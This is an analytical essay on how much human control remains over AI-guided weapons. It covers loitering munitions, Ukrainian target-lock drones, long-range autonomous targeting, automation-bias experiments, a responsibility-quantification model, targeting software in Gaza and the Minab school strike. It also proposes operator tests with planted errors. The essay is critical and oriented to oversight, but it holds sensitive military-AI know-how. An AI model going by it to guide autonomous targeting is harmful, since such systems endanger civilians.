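The last row of the table covers the Hornet, an AI-guided drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply routes (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). The other entries come from Bode and Watts.

| Weapon | Endurance | Range | Main targets | Human role as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 9 hours | 200 km (communication) | Radars | Chooses the area and frequency bands |
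| Harop | Not established | Not established | Air defences and other high-value targets | Selects the target on video and can abort |
| Switchblade 300 | 15 minutes | 10 km | Soldiers and light vehicles | Designates a target, which the munition then tracks |
| Kargu-2 | 30 minutes | 10 km | Soldiers and light vehicles | Carries out the strike, according to the manufacturer |
| Lancet-3 | 40 minutes | 40 km | Armoured vehicles | Appears to approve the strike |
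| Hornet | Not established | Over 160 km | Supply vehicles | Chooses the area; any later approval is unclear |

The Harpy, the oldest weapon in the table, has the longest known endurance, at 9 hours. The munitions in Bode and Watts's catalogue that attack people or armoured vehicles can fly for between 15 minutes (the Switchblade) and 6 hours. Crews have to foresee what might happen for as long as the munition can fly, so many newer munitions give people more control in this respect.

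A munition might reach a larger area than its published range suggests. The American company Kratos has launched a Switchblade from a larger drone in flight, which adds the larger drone's range to the munition's own.

The range of targets has widened more clearly. Of the 24 munitions, 14 can attack people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. Bode and Watts explain that an armoured fighting vehicle is military by nature and unlikely to be used by civilians, while the status of a bridge or a person depends on the circumstances.

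### What the 2023 study found

As in their study of air defence, Bode and Watts relied on public sources, many of them from manufacturers. They chose munitions from both established and newer producers, including some that had been used in combat and some that had not entered service, such as the British Fire Shadow. They also examined how forces had used these weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They left out Iran's Shahed-136, partly because it may not count as a loitering munition.

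Bode and Watts are mainly concerned about unpredictability. The longer a munition searches, and the larger or more complicated the area, the less its crew can foresee when and where it will explode, or whom it will hit. A munition with a range of 50 kilometres could in principle strike anywhere in a circle of about 7,900 square kilometres. They compare this with the effects of inaccurate explosive weapons, since even a munition that hits its target precisely might hit it anywhere in that area.

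The comparison works best when the last human decision comes at launch. An operator who later sees the target on video and approves the strike knows where the explosion will happen. Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel, whose survey Bode and Watts cite, suggest that the ability to wait may make it easier to distinguish combatants from civilians with loitering munitions than with mortars, rockets or small missiles. This is an advantage only if someone uses the waiting time to check the target.

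Most manufacturers say that a person must authorise each strike, but Bode and Watts doubt that this always amounts to much control. They found at least eight munitions advertised or reported to have some form of target recognition, and they think many have a latent ability to select and attack targets unaided. Operators near the front line may accept the software's suggestions because they are under stress or short of time. The Polish company WB Group claims that one person can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once. These worries are plausible, but they rest largely on research into automation and on accidents with air defence systems, not on observations of munition crews at work.

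### Why its conclusions are hard to verify

Reports about the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, show how uncertain the evidence of autonomous attacks is. In March 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces allied with one of Libya's rival governments had used loitering munitions against retreating fighters a year earlier. The panel wrote that autonomous weapons, including the Kargu-2, "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. News reports described this as possibly the first time a machine had sought out and attacked people on its own. But the passage is one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, and it does not establish which weapons hit the fighters or whether any Kargu-2 chose its own target.

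Before the report came out, the manufacturer, STM, advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". Bode and Watts recount that STM afterwards insisted that the operator carries out the whole strike. A researcher who relied on the company's statements could have recorded that human control had increased, even if the weapon had not changed.

Bode and Watts acknowledge such problems and do not claim to know whether forces use the latent functions. They focused on limits during use and on operators' decisions because little is public about how designers restrict these weapons. Like their air defence study, this study therefore cannot show that people as a whole have lost control. It also mostly compares different munitions rather than successive versions of the same munition.

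In April 2023 Bode and Watts concluded that direct, real-time human control over the choice of target was a widely accepted principle for these weapons, and they urged states to keep it. Some Ukrainian officials already expected the weapons to be used without such control. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, called using loitering munitions without a human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step". Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar said Ukraine had not yet taken that step, although in October 2022 he had said that it already carried out fully robotic operations. He may have meant operations in which robots did not choose targets.

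### Jamming and the last 500 metres

Much of the drone war in Ukraine depends on first-person-view drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. Jamming can cut the pilot's radio link and disrupt satellite navigation. Experts interviewed by UNN describe jamming as one of the main reasons for developing autonomous functions. If the link fails, software can take over and complete the task the pilot gave it.

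NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis, a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A pilot flies it towards the target, selects a vehicle on the screen and waits for a red flash that confirms the lock. The pilot can then let go of the control stick, and the onboard computer flies the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone. NPR's reporters watched the company demonstrate it with an unarmed drone and an old car driven by an employee. The demonstration supports the account of how the lock works, but it doesn't establish how often the lock fails in combat.

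A target lock weakens human control if the pilot still has a working link but cannot override the software. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds, and a pilot in control could use that time to steer away if a child ran into the road. A lock that cannot be overridden removes that chance. If the link has already failed, the pilot cannot steer away anyway, and a drone without guidance may crash somewhere nobody intended. In that case the lock takes no control from the pilot and makes the result more predictable.

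Bode and Watts recommend measures that would make munitions deactivate or destroy themselves when they lose contact with the operator. Ukrainian developers want drones to keep operating when the link fails, because otherwise jamming would be a complete defence. Bode and Watts also suggest preventing munitions from striking people without an operator's authorisation. This is easier to reconcile with target lock, because the pilot has already chosen the target.

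Armed forces can counter jamming without relying on software by replacing the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and gives off no signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones now make up 70 per cent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Their pilots can watch and steer until impact. This is strong evidence that jamming need not remove people from the decision, although it covers only one part of Ukraine's forces. The cable has to be as long as the flight, which makes it impractical for a target 160 kilometres away.

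### Target recognition at long range

At such distances, developers have a stronger reason to let software find the target. Teslova reports that Nick Brown, an analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards "a rough target area" and use AI to direct them onto the military targets they find. He said the developers had trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Recent attacks have hit supply vehicles on routes into occupied southern Ukraine and Crimea.

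If nobody approves the individual targets, the Hornet gives humans the same role as the Harpy does, but with the Harop's wide choice of targets. It is unclear from the published description whether an operator watches the video and confirms each strike or learns of it only afterwards. The phrase "identify and track targets autonomously" does not prove that the software also makes the final decision.

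The type of target matters because a tank is easy to classify as military, but a supply lorry may look much like a civilian one, and civilians use the same roads. Footage of military lorries may help the software recognise particular models, but it will not show who is driving one today or what is in the back.

One expert in UNN's article expects operators to remain necessary even in the medium term. He warns that an error during an unaided flight of 200 kilometres could endanger civilians or friendly troops. He describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it then searches for the target independently. An official could therefore truthfully say that an operator was involved even if that operator had never seen the target.

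Distance is a stronger reason for this change than speed. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that machines make decisions in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or even days. But attacking a lorry on a long supply route does not usually require a decision within microseconds. If the drone can circle and still has a link, its operator may have time to look at the target. At long range, the operator mainly lacks a reliable connection, so a better link could restore human approval in many cases.

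### Regular use, trials and claims

Reports on AI drones often mix very different kinds of evidence, such as use by several units, combat tests and claims about single attacks.

Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have described using the Bumblebee, a drone that can recognise a target, lock onto it and fly to it. Its maker, Swift Beat, belongs to former Google chief Eric Schmidt and is now called Perennial Autonomy, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped", 2026) reports that the drone can work with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" might mean that the drone chooses a target, or only that it flies to one that a person chose earlier.

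LB.ua also reports that a Russian Molniya drone struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, killing three people, and that an analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen the target itself using AI. LB.ua does not give enough evidence for the claim about AI targeting. Investigators can tell from wreckage that a drone carried a computer and recognition software. To show that the software chose this target on this flight, they would need something like a surviving log, or proof that nobody was controlling the drone and that nobody had entered the target before launch. The claim appears in the introduction to an interview with the communications director of The Fourth Law, a company that sells drones with AI guidance.

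Interceptor drones can be highly automated while a human still chooses the target. In June 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced a system that automates 95 per cent of the interception of a Shahed attack drone. According to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, an operator selects the Shahed and orders the attack, and the interceptor does the rest. Fedorov said the system had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. The percentage is a poor measure of human control, because the operator's small share of the work includes the decision to attack.

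| System | What the person chooses | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupynis | The individual vehicle | NPR's report and a company demonstration | In regular use by dozens of units |
| Hornet | The search area; later approval is unclear | Analysts' accounts in Teslova | In combat use |
| Bumblebee | Unclear when it works without a pilot | Soldiers' accounts in LB.ua | In use by at least one brigade |
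| Interceptor | The individual Shahed | The minister's statement | Past combat tests, production expanding |
| Molniya | Nothing after launch, if the claim is right | Reported analysis of wreckage | Claim about one attack |

None of this shows how common AI guidance is. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Fedorov said, after leaving office, that drones carry out more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. That figure covers all drones, including those that pilots fly by hand from launch to impact. Any change in how drones choose targets could therefore affect most of the war's strikes, but the figure does not show how many it has affected so far.

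### Does a human lock preserve control?

The head of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR that humans select the target, and the demonstration supports his claim. The pilot looks at a particular vehicle and decides to attack it a few seconds before impact. This is L1, the level with the most human control on Amoroso and Tamburrini's adapted scale. The software does much the same task as a homing missile, a weapon armed forces have accepted for decades. Locking onto the target can also protect civilians if the alternative is an unguided drone coming down at random.

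This defence depends on conditions that a later version could change. If the software took control 5 kilometres from the target instead of 500 metres, the remaining flight would last 200 seconds at the same speed, long enough for a bus to stop beside the vehicle. The pilot would still have chosen the target, and the drone would still be at L1, but the choice would be less likely to fit the situation at impact.

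Reacquisition could also change the pilot's role. UNN's experts describe software that finds a target again after losing it. If the target is a single tank in an open field, the software carries out the pilot's decision, but in a convoy of five identical lorries, it may pick a different lorry from the one the pilot marked. Developers could then let it accept any lorry in the convoy, and later any lorry on that road. Each change could look like a modest improvement in reliability, but together they would leave the pilot choosing a type of object and an area instead of a specific object.

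The Lupynis already has some of what the next step would require, because its makers trained its software on combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Azhnyuk said technology of this kind can navigate, choose a target or fly towards one without a human. He described drones that designate their own targets as a possibility some years away, but also said Ukraine would lose if Russia let AI make decisions and Ukraine refused to. A government that accepted this reasoning would find it hard to keep leaving the choice of target to the pilot once it believed Russia had stopped doing so, and it could come to believe that on evidence as weak as the claim about the Molniya.

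Even so, accepting one technology does not necessarily lead people to accept another that it makes possible. The Harpy was selecting its own targets decades before Ukrainian pilots began using locks, so armed forces did not need locks to get used to weapons that do this. Long range gives Ukraine a reason to use the Hornet whether or not its other drones have locks. The National Guard has also moved heavily towards cables, which keep the pilot in control, although locks were available.

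How Ukrainian commanders justify new permissions would be better evidence. If they let a unit stop having pilots choose targets because the lock had worked well, the lock would have served as a precedent. If units had drones with target recognition for years and commanders still required a pilot to select each target, that would count strongly against the slippery-slope argument. Based on public information so far, a lock held over a short distance preserves the human choice of target, and the claim that it prepares people to give up that choice is plausible but unproven.

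The Hornet is a more direct test of whether the accepted standard of human control has fallen since 2023. If Ukraine regularly lets it attack vehicles that no person has approved, Ukraine accepts less control than the principle Bode and Watts described. Ukraine may allow such attacks only on certain roads or where it believes there are few civilians, which would restore some control at the planning stage. To find out, an investigator would need to see the orders that define the search area and learn whether video reaches an operator and what the Hornet does when no video gets through.

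## Testing whether operators can still judge and refuse

Even if video from a Hornet reaches an operator who must approve each strike, that operator may have no effect on what the drone hits. Someone who approves every proposal only delays the strikes. Neither a manual nor a run of good results will reveal this problem, because a manual doesn't show how operators behave, and a reliable machine performs equally well whether or not its operator is paying attention. The difference appears only when the machine is wrong. To find out whether its operators can still judge, an armed force has to deliberately introduce errors into the machine's proposals during an exercise and see how the operators respond.

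### A test with planted errors

Testers would put trained crews at the real console and run recorded or simulated missions at the pace of combat. Most of the machine's proposals would be sound, but the testers would plant errors in a few. The machine might label a civilian lorry as military, or rely on a database entry for a building whose use has since changed. Each error needs a clue that a careful operator could find on the screen or by asking someone else, because otherwise operators could catch it only by luck.

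The testers would record four things:

- detection: the share of planted errors about which the operator raises a doubt or asks for more information;
- refusal: the share of planted errors that the operator stops;
- wrongful refusal: the share of sound proposals that the operator stops;
- time per decision, with separate figures for sound and faulty proposals.

An operator may notice something odd and still approve the strike under pressure from a commander, so refusal rates alone do not measure detection. The refusal rate for faulty proposals also means little without the rate for sound ones. Suppose a crew sees 300 proposals, 30 of them faulty, and refuses 24 of the faulty ones (80 per cent) and 27 of the 270 sound ones (10 per cent). The gap of 70 percentage points shows how well the crew tells faulty proposals from sound ones. A crew that refused 80 per cent of both kinds would stop as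 many faulty proposals, but its gap would be zero.

To compare generations of a weapon, testers would keep the scenarios and planted errors the same but use new crews with similar training, since the old crews might remember the answers. They would run the new version at the old pace to see whether a better display helps, then at the pace the force intends to use to see whether operators can keep up when, for example, each has only 25 seconds per target. If operators went from refusing 80 per cent of faulty proposals to refusing 40 per cent, and still wrongly refused 10 per cent of sound ones, their control would have weakened, regardless of the control described in the manual. If commanders knew this and fielded the new version without adding other safeguards, that would be evidence that they accept less control than before.

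Planted errors should be rare, which makes the test longer. A 2016 review of research on automation bias found that people missed more errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that sees a fault in one of every ten proposals will therefore probably be more alert than a crew in the field. If only 2 per cent of proposals were faulty, testers would need 1,500 proposals to include 30 errors. At 45 seconds each, reviewing them would take nearly 19 hours, and testers would have to divide the work among several crews. Even if the crews caught all 30 errors, testers could conclude only that crews miss fewer than about one error in ten, with 95 per cent confidence.

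### Civilians who took a machine's advice

None of the following experiments compares successive versions of a real weapon, but each measures something the operator test would need.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

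People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may make people more willing to follow its advice. But these figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure willingness to take advice, which is not always automation bias. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

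*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task with higher imagined stakes. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

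When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people, and in 67.3 per cent in the second, with 423. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. With a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box, people still changed their minds in 65.1 per cent of cases.

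The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong, but nobody told them that it was guessing, and they never learned whether they had been right. They also could not check for themselves, because the image no longer showed the symbol. The result may therefore reflect their inability to verify an answer as much as their trust in machines. An operator who sees only the software's summary of the evidence has much the same difficulty. However, Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that the work should be repeated with trained personnel.

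### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, wrong AI advice had a predicted 8.3 per cent chance of leading a cadet into error, compared with 18.2 per cent for a civilian.

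This result is encouraging for armed forces. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets also got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and answered three years later, when AI was more familiar. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and background in AI, but it cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between cadets and civilians. More than half of the invited cadets did not complete the survey.

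The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate refusal. The number of trials counted matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which people already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. An operator test should count only cases where the person and the machine disagree.

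Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the label was no guide to the advice's quality. An army that oversells a system could therefore mislead even well-trained operators, much as the US Army's confidence in Patriot misled its crews.

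### From the laboratory to the field

In all three studies people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas operators of a decision-support system often see the machine's proposal first. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 set of experiments on matching faces, found that accuracy dropped steeply when the AI was wrong. It also cites preliminary evidence that people rely on the AI less if they decide for themselves first. The aircraft and missile experiments may therefore underestimate how often operators would accept a bad proposal.

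Other differences could push the results the opposite way. Operators know their equipment, can often ask a colleague, and face real consequences if they are wrong. But they may also be tired, afraid or behind schedule. The experiments show that people sometimes follow bad advice they could have checked, and that the rate differs between groups. A force therefore cannot use the cadets' 8.3 per cent as the error rate of a targeting team and would have to measure its own.

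Asking operators how much they rely on a machine is not enough. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, no participant who received advice from a robot mentioned following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People who distrust a computer's morals might still trust it to recognise a tank, and in targeting, that identification can influence a moral decision even though it is not moral advice.

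### Measuring the operator's share of the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to calculate how much a person contributes to a system's decisions. For a weapon whose software classifies each object before an operator decides whether to attack it, their measure is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, attack or no attack, and Y is the machine's classification. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit if both outcomes are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's classification is known. If the operator always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the operator's share is 0. If knowing the classification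 does not reduce uncertainty about the outcome, the share is 1.

In an invented example, half of all objects are targets, and the machine is equally likely to err on targets and non-targets. The operator sees 40 per cent of the objects clearly enough to correct any mistake, and otherwise accepts the machine's classification. Attack and no attack are then equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If the machine is 90 per cent accurate, the operator changes 0.4 × 0.1 = 4 per cent of its decisions. The entropy formula gives 0.24 bits for p = 0.04, so the operator's share is 24 per cent.

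| Machine's accuracy | Machine's errors per 1,000 objects | Errors the operator corrects | Errors left | Operator's share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 300 | 120 | 180 | 53% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 24% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4% |

Douer and Meyer use a more elaborate model in which the operator and the machine observe different features of an object, and the operator knows how good the machine is and weighs its advice rationally. In their main example, the operator's share drops below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive (able to tell targets from other objects) as the operator, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. The share is higher if the operator and the machine's designers disagree strongly about how bad each kind of mistake is, because the operator then has a reason to discount the machine's advice.

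The model leaves out time, so a person with an hour to decide and a person with five seconds can receive the same score. It also gives the same score to operators in the loop and on the loop if they have the same information and authority. Douer and Meyer take this as a sign that the distinction sometimes matters less than people think. That may be true when operators have time to act, but a veto has no effect if it comes too late.

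### Out of control or not needed?

In all three versions of the invented case, the operator catches 40 per cent of the machine's errors. The operator's share falls from 53 to 4 per cent only because there are fewer errors to catch. A low share could therefore mean either that a person has lost the ability to correct the machine or that they seldom have a reason to.

A high share isn't necessarily good either. An operator who ignored the machine and decided by tossing a coin would score 100 per cent.

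Testers can separate the two explanations for a low share by planting errors. If they put 100 detectable errors into the missions of the 99 per cent accurate version, one operator might stop 40 and another only 2. Both would approve nearly everything in normal use, but the first would be much more likely to refuse when the machine was wrong. The share measures only how much an operator changes in normal use, so testers need planted errors to find out how much the operator could change if the machine failed.

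People who care mainly about results may still question paying an operator to correct 4 decisions in 1,000. In this example, 2 of those corrections prevent attacks on something that was not a target, which may justify the salary, though less convincingly if the operator's delays let enemy missiles through. People who believe a human ought to hold authority over each attack will care more about the operator's ability to refuse than about how often the operator uses it. On that view, an operator who rarely refuses is still useful if they review each decision, just as a second signatory at a bank is useful if she reads every payment but rejects only one in a thousand.

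A machine with an average accuracy of 99 per cent may also be wrong almost every time it assesses one particular kind of object. This can happen if its ten errors in 1,000 are all of the same kind, such as schools in former military buildings. The operator is needed only for those ten objects but does not know in advance which they are. Douer and Meyer conclude that people contribute significantly only when they add something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. An operator who examines the same outdated record as the software can approve the wrong target even when attentive, unhurried and free to refuse.

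### Software that proposes targets in Gaza and Ukraine

In Gaza, Israel's armed forces have used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. Early press reports claimed staff had only seconds to decide whether to strike someone Lavender had suggested. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, citing a later Washington Post report. They instead attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept.

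If they are right, the decisive human choice came before the approval. Suppose commanders accept as a target anyone the software rates as at least 90 per cent likely to be a fighter. Even if the ratings are accurate, about one in ten of the people who only just reach that threshold will not be fighters. Commanders accept that risk when they set the threshold, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each name may do little to reduce it if the review only confirms the score.

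Review times alone don't show how much control people had in Gaza. A few seconds would be alarming if nobody else had examined the case, but less so if analysts had already spent a day on it. An investigator would need to know how long each person spent, what information they had, and how many suggestions they refused and why.

Ukraine uses systems such as Delta, Kropyva and GisArta to combine battlefield data and provide recommendations. Its Avengers platform picks out military vehicles in drone video. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. A person may therefore contribute most by finding what the software misses. But an analyst who gets used to checking what the software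 highlights might stop searching the rest of the picture. Testers could measure this by including hidden vehicles that the software does not mark.

If a system's accuracy is public, outsiders can roughly check its human reviewers without an experiment. Maven, an American targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times. The software may have improved since. If 40 per cent of a system's proposals were wrong and reviewers accepted 95 per cent of all proposals, they would be rejecting at most one in eight of the wrong ones.

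### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, the United States struck Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. US forces had used Maven to prepare targets for the campaign. Military Times reports that Maven can combine intelligence, recommend weapons and rank targets, and that it uses Anthropic's Claude model to draft legal justifications for strikes.

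The school stood on land that had once been part of a neighbouring military compound. Satellite images showed a wall, separate entrances and a playground years before the attack. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as military. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators regarded the analyst's missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

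AI's role is less certain. Early in the inquiry, anonymous officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike, according to Gizmodo. Bloomberg later reported, citing officials familiar with the Pentagon investigation, that heavy reliance on AI had contributed. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

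These accounts can all be true, since the software may have worked as designed while people relied on it for a check that it did not perform. But nobody outside the government can yet confirm this, because the Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-October. Officials were then planning to withhold them until after the November elections at the earliest. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding does not settle what the software did. The public evidence does not establish that an AI system chose the school or decided to attack it.

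If Bloomberg's account is right, the staff made an error of omission, meaning they failed to act because the machine gave no warning. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors because every participant who had a chance to reconsider had first received advice. An operator test should include proposals that look normal on the screen but conflict with a record elsewhere, and measure how often operators check that record. After the attack, Palantir built tools to search for such inconsistencies. These tools might catch another outdated record, but they could also give staff more reason to assume that the software has already checked.

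The pace of the campaign probably made checking harder. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and also pointed to cuts in the staff responsible for protecting civilians. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. The review time per target can't be calculated from this rate alone, because many people worked in parallel and may have prepared targets before the war. An investigator would also need to know how many people reviewed the targets and when they began.

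### When human approval makes the result worse

Some critics of requiring human approval argue that it can cause mistakes as well as prevent them. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew misjudged an airliner despite accurate data. They say the crew rejected a correct identification by the Aegis system, but Aegis had left the identification to the crew.

In a hypothetical case, a machine proposes 100 strikes, of which 95 are sound. An operator refuses 3 of the 5 faulty proposals and 10 of the sound ones. The machine alone would have made 5 mistakes, and together they make 12. The mistakes are not equivalent, though, since the operator has prevented 3 wrongful strikes and 10 legitimate ones. Many people would accept that exchange if the targets were supply lorries. But if the 10 legitimate targets were missiles heading for a city, requiring the operator's approval could lead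 to far more deaths than it prevented.

The operator's powers also matter. An operator who may attack something that the machine has classified as harmless, as the Vincennes crew could, can turn a correct decision not to attack into a wrongful strike. This cannot happen if the operator can only refuse attacks. A force could reduce the risk by requiring the operator and the machine to agree before an attack, but it would then lose targets whenever either of them wrongly objected.

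False comfort is harder to measure than extra mistakes. Engineers may tolerate weaker software because an operator will check it, while the operator relaxes because engineers have tested it. Commanders can then point to two safeguards when neither is very effective. If something goes wrong, the operator may be blamed for an outcome they could barely influence, which some researchers call being a "moral crumple zone". Douer and Meyer think armed forces will eventually have to choose between removing people from highly capable systems and limiting those systems, because people kept in highly capable systems may be there only to satisfy a rule.

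That choice assumes that machines will outperform people at most of the relevant tasks, including telling fighters from civilians. Douer and Meyer call this almost certain for future weapons, but they do not test it. A force could test it for its own weapons by running the same missions with the machine alone, operators alone, and both together. If the combination did worse than the machine alone, the force would still need to find out whether approval itself was the problem or whether the operators had too little time, training or independent information to make approval useful.

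## Deciding where reduced control becomes unacceptable

A test with planted errors may show that crews stop 40 per cent of faulty strikes with a new munition, down from 80 per cent with the old one. The test cannot establish whether 40 per cent is enough, because that depends on whether human control is meant to keep attacks lawful, make sure that someone can answer for a death, or prevent mistakes. A weapon can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

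To illustrate these differences, suppose the hypothetical munition with three versions searches for military vehicles on roads that civilians also use. A proper review of each target takes 45 seconds. The operator has 300 seconds per target in version 1, 75 in version 2 and 25 in version 3.

### Can the user foresee and limit the effects?

The legal test is whether the people using a weapon can foresee and limit its effects well enough to apply humanitarian law. The *Rolling text* (2025), the December working draft from the CCW's expert group, turns this test into a rule that would forbid the use of lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

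Supporters of this test can argue that it follows from duties every commander already has. Nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without some idea of where a weapon will strike and who will be nearby. The test also allows any division of labour between designers, planners and operators, because it concerns what the weapon does, not who activates it. It also identifies features a reviewer can measure. The draft directs states to limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself, and these are mostly the same as the control parameters.

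Planners have to check 1 square kilometre and consider 2 possible strikes for version 1, compared with 400 square kilometres and 24 strikes for version 3. They could say little about who will be on the roads in the larger area, so lawful use of version 3 there would depend heavily on the operator's check, and 25 seconds is too short for that check. Version 3 could be acceptable with the same 25 seconds over a stretch of sea closed to civilian ships.

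The draft is weak because it requires people to anticipate effects "adequately" without saying how to measure adequacy. An army will decide what is adequate for version 3 of a weapon after it has grown used to version 2. A weapon that nobody supervises can also pass the test, as long as its effects are predictable. Many military lawyers would consider that an advantage of the test.

### Can anyone answer for the death?

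People who apply a moral test think an attack can be wrong even if it is lawful and hits the right target. Part of their argument concerns dignity. A soldier who kills an enemy has at least recognised a human being and decided to end that person's life, and could have decided otherwise, perhaps because the enemy had dropped his rifle. A machine that matches sensor readings to a profile does not recognise the person as a human being, so on this view the killing wrongs that person however accurate the machine is.

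One objection to the dignity argument is that war has always killed people whom nobody looked at. A gunner who shells a trench does not recognise the men in it either. Defenders of the argument answer that the gunner, or someone directing the fire, chose that trench, whereas nobody chooses the particular people whom a searching weapon finds. This answer is strong against a munition that searches a town for people, but much weaker against one that attacks an unoccupied radar.

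The other part of the argument is about responsibility. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, one delegation in the expert group argued that states need human control to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's operation leads to a war crime. The December draft already says that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But such a rule only guarantees that the army can name somebody. If version 3 hits a bus, the army can blame the operator who approved the strike, even though that operator had only 25 seconds to do a job that takes 45.

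A stricter form of the test requires a person who knew enough to judge the strike and had the power to stop it. The operator of version 1 or 2 could be that person. For version 3, the best candidate is the commander who gave one operator 12 munitions. A court may well accept that, but the commander would be answering for a staffing decision, and nobody would have properly considered the bus.

### Does the new version kill fewer people by mistake?

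People who judge weapons by performance regard both of these tests as indirect. To them, a civilian death is equally bad whether an exhausted operator or software caused it. If a more autonomous version made fewer mistakes, an army that kept the old one to preserve the operator's role would be letting people die for a principle they never agreed to. Governments use this argument too. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript without official status, records Russia telling a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could significantly reduce the kind of harm humanitarian law tries to prevent.

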